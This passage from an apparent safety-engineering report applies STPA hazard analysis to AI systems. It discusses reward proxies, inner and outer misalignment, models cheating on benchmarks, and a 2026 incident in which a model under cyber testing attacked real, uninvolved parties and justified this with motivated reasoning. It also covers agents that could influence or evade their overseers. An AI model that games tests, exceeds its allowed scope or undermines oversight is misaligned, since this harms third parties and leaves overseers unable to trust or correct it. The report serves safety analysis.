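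Retraining makes such checks harder. When an engineer edits conventional dosing code, colleagues can see which lines changed and reconsider the UCAs that depend on them. Retraining a network can alter its response in any context, so every row of an old analysis is open to doubt. In peralice's small experiment, telling the model it was in a benchmark sharply reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 but hardly affected Fable 5.1. After that single update, an analyst would have had to change the variable's entry in the context table from "doesn't matter" to "matters a great deal".

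STPA can at least include the update as a control action. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) does this for an app that recommends hiking trails. In one of its unsafe control actions, data scientists upgrade the model without thorough analysis, and the loss scenario is that they trust the new version too much to check how it works with the app's data sources. The resulting constraint is to rerun the safety tests before switching versions. How much protection this gives depends on whether the tests include the contexts in which the new version behaves differently.

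### Two meanings of emergence

In system safety, an emergent property belongs to the whole system and arises from how its parts interact. Two people who each behave safely alone may still create a danger together. Safety is always emergent in this sense, even in a system without a computer, and STPA was designed to deal with such properties. In machine learning, "emergent" usually refers to an ability or behaviour of the model that its developers did not plan.

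Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave an example of unplanned behaviour in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when they changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class.

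An analyst could have written the relevant UCA beforehand, since "the assistant gives dangerous advice to a user who may follow it" is an obvious entry for any chatbot. This supports using abstract contexts. The loss scenario would have been much harder to foresee, because few people reviewing the coding examples would have expected them to affect advice on other subjects. New abilities can also make the list of control actions incomplete, as Rismani and colleagues warn in their guideline. An agent that learns to write its own tools can act in ways that the control structure does not include.

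### Three systems analysed with STPA

In the 2026 version of their study, Rismani and colleagues report how well each step of STPA worked on three systems. The first is a linear regression model, developed in the Netherlands, that warns clinicians of late-onset sepsis in premature infants. The second is the Canadian insulin controller trained by reinforcement learning, which was still at the research stage. In the third, artists use text-to-image models to draft storyboards. The team drew three system boundaries for each case and a control diagram for each boundary. From this work they developed a guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

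The first step needed what they call a substantive reinterpretation. Their list of losses includes privacy, quality of life and creativity as well as death and injury, and stakeholders may disagree about which of these matter. They also drew the boundaries around the processes of developing and using a model instead of around the model itself, because the people they consulted had little insight into what the model had learned and little control over it. For the image generator, "use of the platform" was too vague a boundary to show who could control a hazard. They narrowed it to making and publishing a particular output, where someone controls the prompt, the filters and the decision to publish.

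In the second step, some components had no fixed role. The sepsis alarm is feedback to physicians if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the alarm system becomes a controller above them, which changes the diagram and adds a control action. A change in hospital policy can therefore also make an analysis out of date, even if the model stays the same.

The third step needed little modification. The team found 33 UCAs for the sepsis system and 47 for the image generator across their three boundaries, and 17 for the artificial pancreas in operation. These UCAs included malfunctions, poor design decisions and coordination failures, such as a team sending its safety requirements too late. The fourth step also worked well, but it needed a new class of loss scenario for evolving capabilities, in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards. Rismani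 and colleagues consider this class unique to AI. Leveson's nurse example suggests that the general problem is older, although retraining is a new cause of it.

The success of the third step is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the UCAs are decisions by people, for whom the method already worked, and others have hardly any context. One of the insulin examples is that the agent sets too large a dose, which restates the hazard without specifying the patient's condition. In the guideline's running example, COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, the context for "the judge enters incorrect information" is that the judge is entering data. This describes when the action happens but not what makes it unsafe. The study therefore shows that analysts can apply the four types of UCA to AI systems, but provides much less evidence that they can specify the contexts. None of the three cases involved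 the kind of agent that tidies files.

### Who does the analysis, and whether language models can help

The results also depend on the analyst. In all three cases studied by Rismani and colleagues, the lead author carried out or led the analysis, and experts and co-authors checked it. Analysing each boundary of the image generator took 10 to 12 hours. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values affect what they find, and that a method flexible enough to include social factors also allows analysts to leave them out. They recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists.

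Language models can produce such lists cheaply. For the hiking app, Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to go from 20 stakeholders to 145 losses and then to 1,159 hazards, in a few minutes and for less than two dollars. Under human supervision, they merged these hazards into 50. Some were useful, such as recommending trails in hazardous conditions, which they say they would not have anticipated without a systematic analysis. Others, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing features, not hazards in the Handbook's sense. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models achieved high accuracy on STPA tasks in tests using analyses that engineers and researchers had built. Good results on finished analyses show that a model can save engineers time, but they do not show that it would find anything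 the engineers had missed.

The tools also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool and finds, among other things, that someone could manipulate the analysis by tampering with the system description, and that the tool could email a report with unresolved validation errors.

Comparing lists, as Rismani and colleagues suggest, could give a rough measure of coverage. Suppose one analyst finds 40 loss scenarios and another finds 50, with 20 in common. The second analyst found half of the first one's scenarios, so if the two worked independently, the second list probably contains about half of all scenarios. The total would then be about 100, with about 30 on neither list. Two runs of the same language model would not be independent. They would tend to miss the same scenarios, and the large overlap between their lists would make the coverage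 look better than it was.

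## Hazards that come from the controller's objective

A learned controller can have accurate beliefs, sound feedback and working actuators and still cause harm because its objective is wrong. For example, a neural network that doses insulin might track active insulin perfectly and still give a dangerous dose because similar doses scored well in training. Even a complete list of the contexts in which a controller acts unsafely would not explain why it does so.

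In principle, STPA already covers hazards that come from the controller's objective. Goals are among the inputs to the control algorithm, so a controller with bad goals has a flawed control algorithm, and the first of Dobbe's four conditions for control is a goal. Barrett and colleagues list three ways in which a control algorithm can be inadequate: its specification is wrong, its implementation doesn't match the specification, or the process has changed so that the algorithm no longer suits it. In handwritten code, an engineer can trace each of these flaws to a document or a line of code and correct it. A learned controller's objective is harder to trace. Developers turn a written requirement into a reward, and training turns the reward into whatever objective the network ends up with. Errors can enter at any of these stages, and STPA handles some of them much better than others.

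### A wrong requirement

Suppose the pump must keep the patient's average glucose at 7 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), which is a reasonable target. A network could meet this requirement by keeping the patient at 3 mmol/L for half the day and 11 for the other half. The average would be 7, but the patient's glucose would be dangerously low for twelve hours.

STPA handles this case well because the analyst derives constraints from the losses rather than from the requirement. UCA-2 classifies infusing insulin while glucose is below target and falling as unsafe, but the requirement allows it, so the analyst can see the conflict and have the requirement rewritten. The Mars Polar Lander had the same kind of fault in its requirements. The analysis here would be the same if the controller were not a neural network.

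### A reward that measures a proxy

Suppose the controller is correctly required to keep glucose in the target range and never cause a severe low. The developers train the network on simulated patients and give it one point for every hour in range, because time in range is easy to measure. Two dosing policies are available. The figures below are invented, and each row covers 100 hours.

| Policy | Hours in range | Hours too high | Hours severely low | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 5 | Score with a penalty of 20 |
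|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Aggressive | 80 | 19 | 1 | 80 | 75 | 60 |

With no penalty, training favours the aggressive policy, which leaves the patient severely low for about 100 minutes a week. The obvious fix is to subtract *p* points for each hour of severe low. The aggressive policy then scores 80 − *p*, so the cautious policy scores higher only if *p* is more than 10. If severe lows took up only 0.1 per cent of the time, the aggressive policy would score 80 − 0.1*p*, and *p* would have to be more than 100. Rarer harms therefore need larger penalties. Whoever sets *p* is deciding, possibly without realising it, how many hours in range are worth an hour in which the patient may be unconscious.

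The analyst can find the dangerous doses without knowing the reward, since they fall under UCA-2 or UCA-4 (infusion kept raised too long). A hard limit that cuts the infusion in those contexts blocks these doses whatever the reward, if the data the limit relies on are sound.

However, a limit has to be tighter to guard against a bad objective than against a faulty part. If the limit depends only on current glucose, a network trained with it switched on can still earn points by giving a large dose while glucose is in range, which causes a low an hour later. A random fault will only occasionally produce a harmful dose that the limit allows, but training steers the network towards any such dose that raises its score. Zhou and colleagues tested their monitor on injected faults, so their results are little evidence of how it would perform against a network trained to score well despite it.

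The analyst can also catch the proxy earlier with a development loop like those in DeepSTPA, where setting the reward is a control action. One UCA would be that the team rewards time in range alone while some dosing policies increase time in range but also cause severe lows (H-1). A likely loss scenario is that the team compares policies using the same score that it rewards, so it sees that 80 beats 70 but doesn't see the lows. The constraint is to report severe lows separately from the reward. Finding this takes little imagination, because the analyst can check, for each hazard already listed, whether any term in the reward would fall if it happened, and none would for H-1.

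### A goal that nobody rewarded

Suppose the developers fix the penalty and correctly calculate the reward from the simulated patient's true glucose. Training may still produce a network that keeps the sensor reading in range rather than the patient's glucose, because every simulated sensor is accurate and both behaviors get the same reward. The difference appears only when a real patient lies on the sensor, the reading falls even though the patient's glucose has not, and the network stops the insulin.

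This report used the same event earlier as an example of a false belief, and both descriptions fit what the pump does. An engineer could tell them apart by giving the network a finger-prick measurement that shows normal glucose. A controller with a false belief should then resume the insulin, while one that pursues a good reading might not. The distinction hardly matters for a pump, because an alarm for insulin that has been off too long protects the patient in both cases.

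An analyst can record this fault as a flawed control algorithm, or as the development team's false belief about what it has trained. Neither entry helps much with finding the fault, because the requirement, the reward and the test scores are all correct. To find it, the team would have to guess a plausible substitute for the intended goal, then test the network in conditions where the two goals lead to different doses. STPA prompts the team to consider whether the network has learned a substitute goal, but gives little help in guessing which one.

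### Where no limit can be written

The limit on the pump works because an engineer can measure or calculate glucose and active insulin. A harder case is a language model that summarises medical studies for doctors and was trained on their ratings. The ratings are a proxy for accuracy, since a busy doctor may prefer a confident summary to an accurate one. One UCA is that the model leaves out a contrary finding when that finding would change the doctor's treatment. As with the file agent, the UCA is easy to write, but no engineer can turn it into a rule that software could check. A second model could do the checking, but its objective would also come from training, so the analyst would have to ask the same questions about it.

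The designers can still limit the consequences, for example by requiring doctors to read the original study before they change a prescription, but this uses up much of the time the assistant was meant to save. Limits on what an AI can access, such as files, money or networks, are usually easier to write than limits on the quality of its judgement. When the danger comes from the AI's judgement, safety depends on its objective, and STPA can describe that dependence but can't remove it.

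### Misalignment as a supervisor's mistake

AI researchers call a wrong objective "misalignment". In outer misalignment, the reward specifies the wrong goal, as in the time-in-range example. In inner misalignment, training produces a goal other than the rewarded one, as in the sensor-reading example. Barrett and colleagues include both in their framework. One row of their table describes an AI whose goals differ from those its designer intended, and which complies with commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. They attribute this to outer misalignment, agency and situational awareness, and classify it as a failure of the controller's process model.

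The controller in that row is the human supervisor, and the unsafe control action is failing to use the kill switch or letting the AI run for too long. This classification explains why a clinic that believes its pumps avoid lows above all else will leave them running, and the remedy is a test that can tell the intended objective from the actual one. It does not explain the pump's behaviour, because the pump would go on giving the same doses even if the clinic learned the truth, until someone switched it off. The framework covers only the operating phase, so it leaves out the training that produced the objective.

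How a wrong objective is classified also depends on where the analyst places the AI in the control diagram. When human supervisors know they should shut a system down but are unwilling to because their company depends on it, Barrett and colleagues classify this as an inadequate control algorithm. An AI that knew the facts but had the wrong priorities would have the same flaw, but because they draw the AI as part of the controlled process, they treat its priorities as something a supervisor got wrong. They also list wrong AI goals as a fault in the controlled process, next to a different case in which the AI refuses a command because obeying would breach a safety constraint. A supervisor who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether wrong goals or a safety constraint caused it.

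Barrett and colleagues state that the framework does not attempt to address alignment, and that its use for AI far more capable than today's is an open question on which there can be no evidence yet.

### When better information does not help

An incident in July 2026 let researchers test whether a real unsafe action came from a false belief or a wrong objective. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it attacked a software project whose maintainer was not involved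 in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had stated in its reasoning that the people it was attacking were simulated. An STPA analyst would naturally write a loss scenario in which the agent's process model wrongly represents the target as part of the exercise, and would recommend giving the agent better information.

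In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried that remedy in simulated replays. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model carried forward, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the target was real and uninvolved. With about four, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When left to continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16. An explicit instruction not to attack was much more effective, stopping the attack in 22 of 25 runs.

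If the false belief had been the cause, the added information should have stopped the attacks. It didn't, which suggests that the cause was the control algorithm. The two causes are hard to separate, though, because the model often kept arguing, badly, that its target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all supporting that conclusion. Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic. They call this "motivated reasoning" and explain it by training that favoured completing tasks. Their evidence for that explanation is indirect, since they lacked details of the training and studied the models' own reasoning and answers.

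If this is right, adding the missing category to STPA would not be enough. An analyst corrects a false belief expecting better decisions to follow. In this model, decisions also seem to influence beliefs, so a corrected belief may not last if it interferes with the task.

Questioning a model cannot replace observing its behavior, because a model can give the right answer when asked and then act against it, as Mythos 5 did. In other tests, UK AISI found that models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules.

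### One diagram, eight models

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security tasks and measured how often each carried an attack on an uninvolved party to its final stage. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1 per cent or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none.

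An analyst would draw the same control structure for all eight models and write the same UCA. Nobody could predict from the diagram of the system in operation that one model would do this in most runs and another in none. AISI's tests for cheating also showed differences between models, though smaller ones. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. AISI attributes such behaviour largely to training techniques and not only to capability, as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Those techniques would appear in a development loop, if the analyst drew one.

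The rates alone also don't show which models have better objectives. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, as was Mythos 5's. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or out of scope. The two models both have a rate of zero, but the analysis needs different loss scenarios for them, and their rates might differ in an environment with fewer obstacles.

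The models' awareness of being tested also complicates the comparison. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, whereas the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Their better behaviour could come from better objectives or from better recognition of tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent, by contrast, may overstate what it would do on a real network, because it stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The safest reading is that training greatly affects how often a UCA occurs, but that nobody yet knows how much of the recent improvement would persist outside a test.

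### An AI that can influence its overseers

In a control structure, commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Unlike a valve, a capable AI might mislead the people who supervise it, write software they rely on, or help someone weaken the laws that bind its developer. It could do this on a person's instructions or in pursuit of its own goal. The controllers drawn above the AI would then no longer be independent of it, and one compromised layer could make the next easier to compromise.

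STPA's notation can represent such influence, since the analyst can draw an arrow from the AI to its supervisor and ask when the action it represents would be unsafe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies how an AI developer uses a coding agent internally. One of its eight hazards is that the system under evaluation influences the criteria, tools or data by which people judge it. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that people must keep those criteria, tools and data independent of the system.

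They used public documents to model a generic developer, with a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent as controllers. In one of their UCAs, the oversight team stops an instance of the agent too late, after it has produced harmful outputs. This UCA does not specify the agent's motive, so it applies equally to an agent that misunderstood its task and to one that was trying to do damage, and a faster stop would help with both.

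The agent's motive matters again when the team sets a time limit for the command. If the agent only makes mistakes, the team can estimate from past incidents how quickly damage builds up. Past incidents would be a poor guide if the agent is working against the team, because it could choose when to act. Such an agent might also ignore the command, which calls for a separate loss scenario.

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that they could apply STPA in its default form and that it produced findings that testing the model alone would have missed. This is plausible because the findings concern delays between people and the agent. However, Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice.

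Carlucci and colleagues had more trouble with Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). An analyst uses FRAM to look for accidents that arise when ordinary variations in several activities combine, even though nothing has failed. FRAM assumes that technology varies little, which Carlucci and colleagues had to override for an AI agent. It also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. None of the patterns they found requires the agent to behave strategically, but they accept that an agent that adapted its behaviour to evade controls would violate this second assumption.

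STPA doesn't depend on good faith in this way, because a safety constraint forbids a hazardous state whatever causes it. An analyst who doubts an agent's goals can treat the agent as part of the worst-case environment and ask which constraints would hold no matter what command it gave. A well-designed limit on an insulin pump would hold. Very few constraints would hold for the assistant that summarises medical studies, and perhaps none would for an AI that can outthink its supervisors. Barrett and colleagues see some value even in that result, because designers who try to model an effective control structure and find that none exists have learned that they should not build the system.
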